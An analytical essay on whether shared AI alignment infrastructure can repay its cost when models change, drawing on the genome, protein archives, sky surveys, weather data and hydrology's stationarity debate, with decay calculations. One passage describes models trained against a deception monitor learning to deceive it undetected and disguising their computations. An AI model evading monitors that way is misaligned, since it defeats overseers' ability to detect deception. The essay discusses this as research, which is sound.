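# Does research infrastructure need a target that holds still? The genome, the internet and AI alignment

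## The analogy with the genome and the objection that AI does not hold still

Research infrastructure is a dataset, instrument, software tool or service that someone builds once and many research projects then use. Examples include public archives of DNA sequences, large telescopes and particle accelerators. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to check that they do. Some alignment researchers and funders want more shared infrastructure for the field, and they cite the successes of biology and astronomy. The usual objection is that genes, proteins and stars stay much the same while scientists study them, whereas AI developers replace their systems every few months, so a detailed description of one system may be of little use by the time it is finished.

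Shared infrastructure, such as a dataset, saves money overall once enough projects use it. If a dataset costs C to build and saves each project s, it breaks even at C/s projects. A $10 million dataset that saves each project $20,000 breaks even at 500 projects. No single laboratory would build it, because a laboratory recovers only its own s, so governments and foundations usually pay. This calculation also leaves out the value of projects that nobody would have started otherwise. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* reports Boudou and McKeon's finding that extra public computing capacity led researchers to take up newer and less popular topics.

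### The genome, the protein archive and the sky

The Human Genome Project was an international public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003 and read most of the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Battelle, a research contractor, estimated in 2011 that the US government had spent $3.8 billion on it, and that genome sequencing and its surrounding industry had generated $796 billion of economic output by 2010. The foundation of a company that makes sequencing equipment sponsored the estimate, which credits the project with an entire industry, so the second figure is better read as an upper bound than as a measurement. Some of the benefits were far from the original plan. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) points out that the project sped up the genomic technologies behind mRNA vaccines. Biologists have since revised the sequence, but they still use it as a common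 reference.

Since 1971, laboratories have deposited the three-dimensional protein structures they determine by experiment in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI for science* cites an expert estimate that recreating it would cost $15 billion. Most of that is the cost of the experiments, and running the archive costs far less. The archive's most famous use came half a century after it opened, when Google DeepMind used its structures to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, describes AlphaFold as "built on open data". Researchers have since used AlphaFold to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method*. Funders now often ask what the next Protein Data Bank will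 be, and a structural biologist writing for Astera, which funds science, calls the question a "common trope in funding circles".

Gaia, a European Space Agency telescope, surveyed the sky from 2014 to January 2025 and recorded the positions, distances and motions of close to two billion stars. It cost the agency about €740 million. By the time it stopped observing, scientists had published some 13,000 peer-reviewed papers with its data, which the agency releases to everyone at once. Here too, some of the uses had little to do with mapping the galaxy. NASA's New Horizons team used Gaia's star positions to predict where the shadow of a small, distant body would cross the Earth, which let them measure the body before the spacecraft reached it.

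### What alignment researchers share

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chat assistants are language models with further training. A language model is trained automatically on enormous amounts of text "instead of being designed line-by-line by a programmer", as NDIF, an American research computing project, explains. Training produces the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Even the developers cannot tell how the model works just by reading these numbers. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them secret and sells access to the model.

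The weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer, changes with every input. Researchers can also alter this activity directly. In a small example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave the words "The truth is the" to an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, and forced three of its internal numbers, out of many thousands, to a high value. The model then produced something like "lie" where it would have produced "truth". Such experiments belong to interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

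A model generation is the set of AI models that developers release before a more capable set replaces them. Each new generation has new weights and often a changed design.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) defines AI safety infrastructure broadly, as systems and processes outside an AI system that help people research its safety. Four kinds matter most for alignment today.

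One is hosted access to the insides of large models. Loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of specialized memory spread over many machines, which few university groups can arrange. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and software called NNsight turns it into a list of internal numbers to read or overwrite. The server carries out those steps while the model runs and sends back only the results, so many researchers can share one loaded copy. A survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues showed the need for this access. Of the interpretability papers in their sample published since February 2023, 60.6 percent still studied small and much less capable models. NDIF cannot provide access to the insides of closed models, which include the most capable ones.

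Researchers also publish suites of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features that people can label. A feature might stand for mathematical notation or furniture. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's free collection of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma models, first Gemma 2 and later Gemma 3.

Evaluation software runs tests on models and records the results, so that each group does not have to write its own. The UK's AI Security Institute built one such tool, Inspect. An international network of such institutes used Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, in a joint pilot exercise.

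The last kind is the tests themselves. MASK, a shared test set that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, measures honesty. It records a model's answer to a factual question under neutral conditions, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and compares the two answers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure for outside scrutiny among the few needs common to every area it covers.

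### Who draws the comparison

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues draw the analogy with the genome for their own service. They write that scientists in other fields opened up new lines of research by "pooling investments in shared research instruments, databases, and facilities", and that AI researchers could do the same. Eric Ho, the chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, accepted the parallel with the Human Genome Project when an investor put it to him in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, saying "We think about that analogy a lot." However, they were discussing the step from reading a genome to editing it, and Ho has a commercial interest in the comparison.

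*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on AI safety, reviews the genome project, large telescopes and the particle physics laboratory CERN, and finds that AI safety has no comparable central infrastructure. But it does not favor copying the genome project. Governments set that project's goal from above, and some biologists complained at the time that such a narrow focus would stifle curiosity. The essay favors the approach of astronomers and physicists, who pool their resources and then ask governments for money.

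The most detailed proposal is Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They invoke "sequencing a genome, mapping the cosmos, eradicating a virus" and ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the complete wiring of five small-mammal brains, including those of the prairie vole, which bonds for life, and the naked mole-rat, which is unusually cooperative. They hope the circuits that make mammals mostly sociable will suggest how to design the reward signals used to train AI. This is infrastructure for alignment, but its target (the thing it records, measures or tests) is an animal's brain, so the objection applies less directly to it than to infrastructure whose target is an AI model.

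### The objection

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, an essay about interpretability, the study of AI's internal mechanisms, comes closest to stating the objection in full. It argues that interpretability research assumes "fixity of structure", meaning that AI systems will stay similar enough, as they grow more capable, for today's techniques to keep working. The essay's main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer moved information around differently from the recurrent networks it displaced, and much of what researchers had learned about reading those networks lost value. A later design, Mamba, turned out to be mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of the transformer's central mechanism, but researchers still had to alter their tools before they could use them on it. The essay warns that a more drastic change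 could make interpretability research "entirely obsolete", though it also concedes that techniques have so far carried over from older systems to newer ones.

Other papers have measured this turnover. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, used more than 108,000 papers citing 62 language models to measure how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. That span was 23 percent shorter with each later year of release, and she concludes that specializing on any one model is "a depreciating investment". Her estimate leaves out models whose use was still rising, which biases the recent years towards models that peaked early, although the result held when she set minimum ages. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that 71.6 percent of language research papers using closed models relied on at least one version that its developer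 has since deprecated. A third used models that are already shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. Research on retired closed models "expires along with these models", according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

These figures show how fast researchers and developers drop models, not how much of the work on an old model still holds for its successor. Trišović counted papers that use a model as a tool, for instance to classify documents, whereas alignment researchers study the model itself. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, notes more generally that "the durability of a mechanism" cannot be inferred from a model's age. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* addresses the question more directly, reporting that most existing interpretability techniques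 "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments.

AI models might also change because researchers study them. Suppose developers train a model until a monitor that reads its internal activity stops flagging signs of deception. This training favors any weights that the monitor does not flag, including weights that produce deception in a form it does not recognize. Barez and colleagues foresee a possible "interpretability arms race with no clear endpoint", in which models spread or disguise their computations as the tools for reading them improve. They do not claim that this has happened.

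The last objection is that infrastructure may take too long to become useful. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* observes that many people in AI safety believe today's best models are already close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Funders who share that belief back research on current models over basic science with a longer horizon. The essay describes this as regrettable, but the same reasoning can easily be used against infrastructure, because its first large benefits can come long after it is built. AlphaFold 2, for example, came 49 years after the Protein Data Bank opened.

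None of these writers states the whole argument, and several were not writing about infrastructure. The version below is a reconstruction from their separate points.

1. The human genome, the structures of proteins and the sky hold still: they change very little during the decades in which scientists use a record of them.
2. Research infrastructure repays its cost only if its target holds still.
3. AI models change so much from one generation to the next that there is little carry-over, meaning that little of an asset's value survives the arrival of a new model.
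4. AI systems also react to being studied, so the use of the infrastructure itself makes the infrastructure less accurate.
5. The large benefits would come too late, after developers have already built the AI systems that most need aligning.

The success of the genome project, the Protein Data Bank and the sky surveys is therefore little reason to expect infrastructure for alignment to succeed.

The argument concludes only that advocates of alignment infrastructure cannot base their confidence on biology and astronomy. It does not predict that the infrastructure will fail. Most of the argument depends on the claim that infrastructure needs a target that holds still. If that claim is false, it matters much less that stars hold still and AI models do not, and a model's reactions to being studied become one more kind of change for the builders to plan around. The claim about lateness does not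 depend on the rest, because a payoff that takes decades could come too late even if developers never released another model.

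## What it means for a target to hold still

The objection starts from the claim that genomes, proteins and stars hold still while scientists use records of them. The claim is ambiguous because four things about a target can stay fixed or change, often at very different speeds.

A target can be an individual object, such as a particular star or a particular person's DNA. It can also be the object's state at a given moment, such as the star's brightness tonight, or the laws that connect one state with the next. Or it can be the kind of thing the object is, the wider class that people want to draw conclusions about from recorded cases. A geneticist who reads one person's DNA usually wants to learn about people in general, and an engineer who studies a river's past floods wants to know about future ones.

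A pendulum clock holds still in some of these senses and not in others. It can remain the same object for a century, although its state changes constantly as the pendulum swings. The law that sets the time of each swing never changes, so a clockmaker can work it out once and rely on it. Clocks as a kind have changed a great deal, and most made today use a quartz crystal instead of a pendulum. A good manual on pendulums is therefore still correct about the old clock but useless for most new ones.

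### Stationarity

In statistics, "stationary" has a more specific meaning than "unchanging". It describes a process, which is a series of random quantities X(t) indexed by time, such as a river's highest flow in each year t. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) traces the formal definition to the Soviet mathematician Khinchin in 1934. A process is stationary if, for any times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift τ, X(t₁), …, X(tₙ) have the same joint probability distribution as X(t₁+τ), …, X(tₙ+τ).

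Under this definition, the probabilities do not depend on when someone starts watching. For a single time (n = 1), the chance of a flood above a given height must be the same every year. For two times, the relation between years must also stay the same, such as how often one wet year follows another. Researchers often use a weaker version, which Chow, Ferrer and Hsieh describe as routine in many kinds of modeling. It requires only that the average and the covariances (how strongly values at different times vary together) stay the same.

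A fair die rolled every morning is a stationary process, even though the number changes on average five days out of six. If someone swaps in a loaded die, the process is no longer stationary, even if the first roll after the swap matches the one before. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari make the same point with steady flow in a pipe or river, where the water moves but its velocity at each point stays constant. They think the concept's only use is to find what stays constant in something that changes.

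It can be hard to tell from a record whether a process is stationary. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari illustrate this with 1,000 artificial values from a process they knew to be stationary. The first 150 values include a large jump at the 70th and a smaller drop at the 120th. An analyst with only those values would probably divide them into three periods with different averages, and would be wrong. The jumps arise because high values in this process tend to follow high values for long stretches, a property called long-term persistence. In a short record, such a stretch looks much like a real change in the process.

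### The genome, proteins and the sky

Most apparent changes in the human genome are corrections to the record of it. Biologists compare newly read DNA with a standard sequence called the human reference genome. An international consortium assembled the widely used version, GRCh38, from the DNA of several people, released it in 2013 and had issued 13 sets of patches for it by 2019. *Transcriptome driven discovery of novel candidate genes for human neurological disorders* reports that about 200 million letters were missing from it and 230 million were misrepresented. In 2022 another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published a sequence of 3.055 billion letters in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, with no gaps in any chromosome except the Y. The new sequence added the last 8 percent of the genome and 1,956 newly predicted genes, 99 of which probably code for proteins.

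The human genome itself had not changed in the meantime. The missing parts were mostly highly repetitive, and *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* credits several newer sequencing technologies, including some that read very long stretches of DNA at once, with closing the gaps. So a record of a fixed object may need decades of revision simply because the first instruments were not good enough.

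The human pangenome corrects a different shortcoming, which is that the Human Genome Project described a single composite genome even though genomes vary from person to person. A pangenome is a reference built from many people's genomes to cover the differences between them. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's second release, described in *HPRC2*, contains 460 haplotypes (a haplotype is one of the two sets of chromosomes that a person inherits). Together they cover over 99 percent of the common variation found in a large US health study. The consortium also found that a single person's genome contains more than 100,000 variants that the existing references do not describe concisely. The Human Genome Project's reference was still enormously useful, because people's genomes differ at only roughly one letter in a thousand.

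The kind does change, but slowly. Each child is born with several dozen new mutations among some six billion inherited letters, far too few to matter to someone using the reference within a few decades. The state of a genome, meaning which genes are active, differs between a liver cell and a nerve cell and can change within minutes. The sequence contains no record of this, so biologists have had to collect data on gene activity separately.

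Proteins move more than the pictures in the Protein Data Bank suggest. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, shifts between two main shapes as it picks up oxygen and releases it, so structural biologists deposit each shape as a separate entry. A few proteins also evolve while their entries are still in use. Laboratories published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein early in 2020, and by the end of 2021 the Omicron variant had more than 30 mutations in that protein. Its overall shape was still recognizable, so researchers could start from the older structures, but anyone designing antibodies needed new structures.

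The sky changes every night. Stars drift, so astronomers use the motions that Gaia recorded to calculate a star's later position. Some also pulse, flare or explode. Astronomers designed the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years and to send as many as ten million alerts a night about changes.

For some questions, an old record is valuable because the object has since changed. When a star exploded in a neighboring galaxy in February 1987, astronomers could no longer photograph the star as it had been, but they found it in photographs taken years earlier. It was a blue supergiant, although most theorists had expected a red one.

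### How old weather came to train new forecasting models

The weather changes by the hour and never exactly repeats, so yesterday's map is a poor guide to next month. Yet it has one of the most successful archives in science. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts maintains ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The center uses the same modern forecasting program for the whole period. At each step the program makes a short forecast, and the center's software corrects it towards the measurements that balloons, ships, ground stations and satellites made at the time. This produces a complete map for every hour, including places where nobody was measuring.

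Meteorologists built such archives to study the climate and check their forecasts, and AI researchers later used them to train forecasting models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which it published in 2023, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Feeding its predictions back in as input extends the forecast to ten days. GraphCast was more accurate than the European center's leading physics-based forecast on about 90 percent of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead that DeepMind tested.

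This worked because the laws of the atmosphere were the same throughout. Thirty-nine years contain about 57,000 six-hour steps, and each is an example of how one state leads to the next. The atmosphere won't return to its exact state on a given day in 1983, but the same physics still determines how it changes. A record of a changing state can therefore stay useful for decades if it covers enough states, in enough detail, for someone to learn the laws from it.

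GraphCast's developers also found that versions trained on data up to more recent years made somewhat better forecasts, and suggested that these versions had picked up recent weather trends. The range of weather that the model had to forecast had probably changed since 1979, even though the laws of physics had not.

### The dispute over stationarity in hydrology

That range matters much more to the engineers who size dams, flood walls and storm drains. Because they cannot forecast the weather of 2060 day by day, they estimate from past records how often a river will rise above a given height. This works only if the future resembles the past statistically.

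Water managers throughout the developed world had designed their systems around stationarity, the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". The world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure that would have to last for decades. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that planners should stop treating stationarity as the default, because climate change was altering rainfall and river flow.

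Suppose builders use past flood records to make a wall just high enough for a flood with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. If the yearly chance has risen to 2 percent, the 50-year chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, and the builders could not have learned of the rise from the old records.

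Several hydrologists objected. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, argued that long-term persistence makes it very hard to know how rivers behave over long periods, and therefore what a prudent departure from stationarity would be. They suggested that "humility may be more important than physics". An engineer may be better off with a simple model whose flaws everyone understands than with a sophisticated one that may not match reality.

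The flood records gave the critics some support. Villarini and colleagues tested annual flood peaks on 50 American rivers and found it hard to prove that stationarity had ended. The blogger jfleck (2009) summarized their result in *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?*: "they can't seem to find a corpse". Even *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (Hirsch, 2011), by a co-author of the original article, reported very mixed trends in annual floods, with strong clusters of rivers where floods were growing and another where they were shrinking.

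Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, declared stationarity "immortal". Their main argument is that stationarity is a property of models, not of the world. A real river changes, and a hydrologist chooses whether to represent the change with a stationary or a nonstationary model. Any model leaves some variation unexplained, and the modeler has to treat that remainder as stationary to predict anything. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, likewise held that almost every time series has a stationary part.

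They also gave a practical reason for caution. A nonstationary model needs extra parameters to describe the trend. Getting the trend right makes the estimates less biased but more uncertain, because more parameters have to be estimated from the same data, and getting it wrong increases both bias and uncertainty. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis therefore accept a nonstationary model only when something known in advance explains the change. City growth is one example, because paving land changes how rain runs off it and planners often know how much they will pave. Where the future change is unknown, the two researchers would keep a stationary model and allow for more uncertainty.

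Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) conceded part of this in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*. They write a river's behavior as Z = a + bz, where a and b change over time in a way that can be modeled and z is random and stationary. Their original claim was that Z, the flow a dam has to withstand, could no longer be assumed stationary, even though z still is. Critics had also objected that flood records don't show that stationarity has ended. Milly and colleagues replied that once long-term persistence is allowed for, these records alone can hardly ever rule stationarity out, so the failure to do so is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Basic thermodynamics gives independent grounds to expect change, because warmer air holds more water. They also argued that their critics were inconsistent, because widening the uncertainty for future years lets the probability distribution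 change with time, which is nonstationarity by definition.

The critics were right that whether a target "holds still" depends on the quantity someone chooses to model, and a good choice can make a changing target partly constant. But engineers still have to build a wall high enough to stop floods, whether or not they call their model stationary. The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both wanted more data and models that combine physics with statistics, and neither thought a changing target made the old records worthless. Milly and colleagues had written in 2008 that "in a nonstationary world, continuity of observations is critical", and Hirsch drew the same conclusion from his mixed trends.

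American practice has since moved towards the view of Milly and colleagues. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, publishes the national estimates of extreme rainfall that engineers use to design drainage and that many floodplain regulations cite. The current edition, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity, but its successor, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption. One volume will give present-day estimates that account for trends in past observations, and a second will multiply these by adjustment factors from climate models to extend them to 2100. In May 2026, preliminary estimates for the 48 adjoining states were expected by September, according to the National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026).

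The new atlas still relies on old measurements, and the Weather Service is still correcting them. While updating Atlas 14 for the East Coast, its staff found that a rain gauge at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, had caught 11.10 inches on September 16, 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, but the archive listed 1.10 inches. A single missing extreme can noticeably shift the estimates for a place, so the staff checked the handwritten form and corrected the archive 26 years later.

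### Where AI models fit

A released set of model weights is more exactly fixed than any genome. Every copy of the file is identical, whereas even the cells of one person's body differ slightly in their DNA. If someone keeps the file, a researcher in 2040 can study the same Gemma 2 that Google released in 2024.

The model's state changes with every input, but here too AI researchers are better off than most scientists, because they can repeat an input and get the same internal activity, apart from small rounding differences between machines. They can also stop the computation halfway and change one number. Meteorologists can rerun a day's weather with one change only in a simulation. The rules that turn one layer of activity into the next are ordinary arithmetic, and for an open-weight model anyone can read them in the published code.

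Not every model is this stable. The developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it, and some models may keep learning after release. But an individual open-weight model ordinarily does not change, despite the usual complaint that AI "does not hold still". The labels that researchers attach to Gemma 2's features remain as accurate after Google releases Gemma 3.

They may well become less useful, because few people care about Gemma 2 for its own sake. Alignment researchers want to know about the models that developers will deploy next, and those models change. Human genomes resemble each other because people inherit them from common ancestors, but AI models do so only as far as developers reuse designs, data and methods, or training leads different models to similar solutions. Researchers need experiments to find out how much the models have in common.

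The hydrologists' argument is a reason for some caution about the answers. Successive generations of models are not stationary in every respect, since their capabilities keep rising. Some of this change follows a known pattern. A language model's average error in predicting text falls quite smoothly as developers increase its size, data and computing power, but nobody has a comparable formula for how the mechanisms inside models will change. The record is also very short, with only a handful of generations of large language models so far, whereas Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's artificial series was still misleading after 150 observations. It is encouraging when a technique has carried over two or three times, but neither that nor a single failure settles whether it will work in the longer run.

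Premise 1 is therefore true in a narrower sense than it first appears. Over the decades scientists use a record, the laws behind genomes, proteins and stars do not change, and the kinds mostly change very slowly. But their states change all the time, and so do some of the individual objects. AI models differ mainly in how fast the kind changes, so the rest of the objection has to rely on that difference.

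| Target | Individual object | State | Laws | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Nearly fixed for life, with small differences between cells | Gene activity changes within minutes | Fixed | Varies between people, changes very slowly |
| Proteins | Cells constantly replace molecules with near-identical copies | Shape can change in a fraction of a second | Fixed | Changes slowly, except in fast-evolving organisms such as viruses |
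| The sky | Most stars outlast any survey, a few explode | Positions drift, brightness can change overnight | Fixed | Fixed on a human timescale |
| The weather | Storms last for days, the atmosphere persists | Changes hourly | Fixed | The range of weather shifts over decades |
| River floods | The river persists, though people dam and divert it | Flow changes hourly | Physics fixed, but new buildings and dams alter how rain becomes flow | The range of floods is shifting, by an amount that is hard to measure |
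| Open-weight AI model | Exactly fixed while someone keeps the file | Changes with every input, but researchers can reproduce it | Arithmetic fixed and published, regularities across models uncertain | A new generation within months or a few years |

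## How change in the target lowers the return on infrastructure

Premise 2 of the objection, that research infrastructure is worth building only if its target holds still, is too strong as stated. Hydrologists still rely on old flood records although the rivers have changed. But change does lower the return on infrastructure, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The value of an asset that decays

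Suppose a dataset would bring b dollars of benefit a year if it always matched its target. Its usefulness decays at a yearly rate d, and nobody benefits until L years after its builders finish, where L is the payoff lag. Economists also reduce later benefits at a discount rate r, because a funder could have invested the money in the meantime. Four steps give the value of the whole stream of benefits on the day the builders finish.

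1. After t years the dataset keeps a share exp(−dt) of its usefulness, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With d = 0.5 it keeps 61 percent after one year, 37 percent after two and less than 1 percent after ten.
2. A dollar that arrives after t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars today. With r = 0.03, a dollar in ten years is worth 74 cents.
3. Benefits that arrive after t years are therefore worth b·exp(−(r + d)t) a year in today's money.
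4. A stream that starts at one dollar a year and shrinks at a constant rate s is worth 1/s dollars in total. This one starts after L years, at b·exp(−(r + d)L), and shrinks at the rate r + d.

The result is:

present value = b·exp(−(r + d)L) / (r + d)

The table sets b = 1 and r = 0.03, so the values are in years of full benefit. The last column gives the number of projects a year that would have to use the $10 million dataset from the earlier example, which saves each project $20,000, for it to break even.

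| Decay rate d | Payoff lag L | Present value | Projects a year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 24.7 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 0.009 | about 53,000 |
| 0 | 6 months | 32.8 | about 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 1.45 | about 345 |

Fast decay makes the dataset with the six-month lag about 23 times less valuable, and the one with the ten-year lag about 2,600 times less. Both have a shorter useful life, but the slow one also spends ten years losing its usefulness before anyone gains from it. The Protein Data Bank could afford a lag of 49 years before AlphaFold because protein structures hardly decay. At d = 0.5, a structure from 1971 would have kept about one part in 44 billion of its usefulness. (The archive never depended on that one payoff, since biologists used it throughout, and most of its structures are much newer.)

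With AI models, most of the decay comes in steps, when a new generation arrives. If a share c of an asset's value carries over each time and a generation lasts T years, the equivalent decay rate is d = −ln(c)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. With yearly generations, d = 0.5 means that 61 percent carries over. If 90 percent carries over, d is about 0.105, and the value of the asset with the ten-year lag rises from 0.009 to about 1.9. Because this difference is about 200-fold, a rough impression that some of the work carries over doesn't help a funder much.

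### Upkeep

All this assumes that nobody maintains the asset. Suppose instead that its owners adapt it to each new generation at a cost of kC, where C is the original cost and k is a fraction. Continuing is worthwhile if the benefit during one generation, roughly bT, exceeds kC. The original cost affects this decision only through the adaptation cost, because the original money has already been spent.

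Suppose a $10 million set of tools saves $20,000 on each of 200 projects a year, or $4 million in total, but must be adapted to a new generation of models every year. If each adaptation costs 20 percent of the original price, the owners should continue, because they spend $2 million to save users another $4 million. After four generations, the owners have spent $16 million, including $6 million on three adaptations, and users have saved the same amount. Leaving discounting aside, every later generation brings a net gain of $2 million. If each adaptation costs half the original price, the owners should stop when the second generation arrives, because they would spend $5 million to save $4 million. The tools will then have saved only $4 million, and anyone who had foreseen this would not have built them.

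Upkeep can also make an asset with a long payoff lag worth building, but the owners have to pay for years before anyone benefits. With a lag of ten years and upkeep of $2 million a year, the benefits of the same tools are worth about $99 million today, against $67 million for upkeep and $10 million for building. Without upkeep, and with d = 0.5, the benefits would be worth about $38,000. But the gain depends on people using the tools more or less forever. If they stop after 20 years, the benefits are worth $26 million and the upkeep $30 million, so the project loses about $14 million once building is included. In AI alignment, there may be less than 20 years left for a payoff.

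The work needed to adapt an asset can be out of proportion to the value it loses. A new file format may make a tool useless until a programmer spends an afternoon fixing it. A set of human judgments about AI answers may lose only a tenth of its value and still take a lot of work to repair, if nobody knows which judgments are out of date.

### Sudden breaks

Some changes in the target are too drastic for the infrastructure to be repaired. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), the political scientist Kevin Munger recalls that Western political scientists worked hard to interpret the Soviet Union's secretive communications, and that much of what they had learned was useless after 1989. If developers abandoned the transformer, some interpretability tools could become useless too.

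Suppose such a break has the same chance of happening every year, at a rate h. The chance that the asset still works after t years is exp(−ht), so its expected benefit shrinks by that factor, just as it does under discounting. We can therefore replace r + d with r + d + h in the formula. With h = 0.1, the value of an asset with no gradual decay and a ten-year lag falls from 24.7 to 2.1, as if the discount rate had risen from 3 to 13 percent.

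That figure is an average over very different outcomes. The asset has a 37 percent chance of lasting ten years, in which case it is as good as new. Otherwise it returns nothing. A funder can spread this risk by paying for many assets if they break independently, but tools for the same AI model design might all break at once.

### Data, tools, methods and people

A single decay rate can also mislead, because the parts of a project age at different speeds. The data in Gemma Scope are features of particular Gemma models and their labels. The code for training sparse autoencoders is a tool that programmers can adapt to other models. The method of using autoencoders does not depend on any one program, and researchers who learned their skills on Gemma 2 can later take up a different method. The data probably age fastest and the researchers' skills slowest, although researchers also leave the field.

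Suppose that half of a project's value decays at 0.9 a year and the other half at 0.1. The average rate is 0.5, which with a ten-year lag gave a present value of 0.009. Valuing the two halves separately gives a total of about 1.05, more than a hundred times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the durable half. A funder who applies one average rate to the whole project will therefore badly underestimate its long-term value, and one who looks only at the part that is visibly going out of date will underestimate it even more.

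Even data of the same type can lose value at different speeds. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly text from Reddit, a discussion site, became less relevant for predicting conversations, and found that the rate varied by topic. They conclude that where data lose value rapidly, access to a continuous flow of data is worth more than a fixed stock. For a funder, this means paying for collection every year rather than for one large dataset.

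### How fast industrial research loses value

To calculate the return on companies' research, economists need to know how fast the earnings from it decay. For a long time they assumed a rate of 4 to 7 percent a year, by analogy with machines that wear out. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, instead estimated the rate from patent renewals. In many countries owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and the fee rose with the patent's age. An owner who renewed presumably expected to earn at least the fee that year. Pakes and Schankerman could therefore infer how fast earnings fell by comparing the share of patents renewed at each age in countries whose fees rose at different speeds. Using records from the 1930s for Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, they estimated a decay rate of 25 percent a year, with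 a 95 percent confidence interval from 18 to 36 percent.

They checked this against a survey in which companies said how long it took for their research to become "virtually obsolete". The averages were between 8 and 11 years. If "virtually obsolete" means that earnings have fallen to a tenth of their initial level, the decay rate is between 0.21 and 0.29, which agrees well with the estimate from patents.

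Later estimates disagree. Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, used American data from 1987 to 2007 and found rates that varied between high-tech industries and were generally above the traditional assumption of 15 percent. But de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2018), in *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations*, found rates of only 2 to 7 percent. They had a survey of the revenues that Australian patents earned, so they did not have to infer the decay from a model of companies' behavior. An earlier version of the study, *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate*, put the rate at 1 to 5 percent overall but 8 to 9 percent in an invention's first two years. The disagreement matters a great deal when payoffs are slow, because with a ten-year lag, an asset that decays at 0.05 a year is worth about 26 times as much as one that decays at 0.25.

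All of these rates measure how fast the owner's income falls, which can happen because rivals copy an invention or hire away the people who made it. Shared infrastructure, however, is meant to be copied. Pakes and Schankerman note that the rate of decay for society may well be lower than for the company. The figures are therefore a loose guide to how fast a public dataset goes out of date. A closer comparison is the decay that software engineers have measured in fuzzing harnesses, the small programs that connect software to automatic testing tools.

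Still, Pakes and Schankerman's results count against premise 2. Even with decay at 0.18 to 0.36 a year, they calculated that research earned companies a net return of 7.5 to 17.4 percent a year, compared with about 8 percent for ordinary capital. Companies could earn these returns despite the decay partly because the average lag between spending on research and the first revenue was only 1.2 to 2.5 years.

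Pakes and Schankerman also assume that decay starts only when revenue does, so the present value is b·exp(−rL)/(r + d). With d = 0.5 and a ten-year lag, this gives 1.40, compared with 0.009 from the formula above. Their version suits a product that nobody can copy or overtake until it is on sale. The formula above suits a detailed record of a particular AI model, which goes out of date whether or not anyone has used it. Builders can partly control which formula applies to them. If they spend the early years on general tools and training, and choose which models to record only at the end, much less of their work goes out of date before it is used.

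### Munger on knowledge that decays

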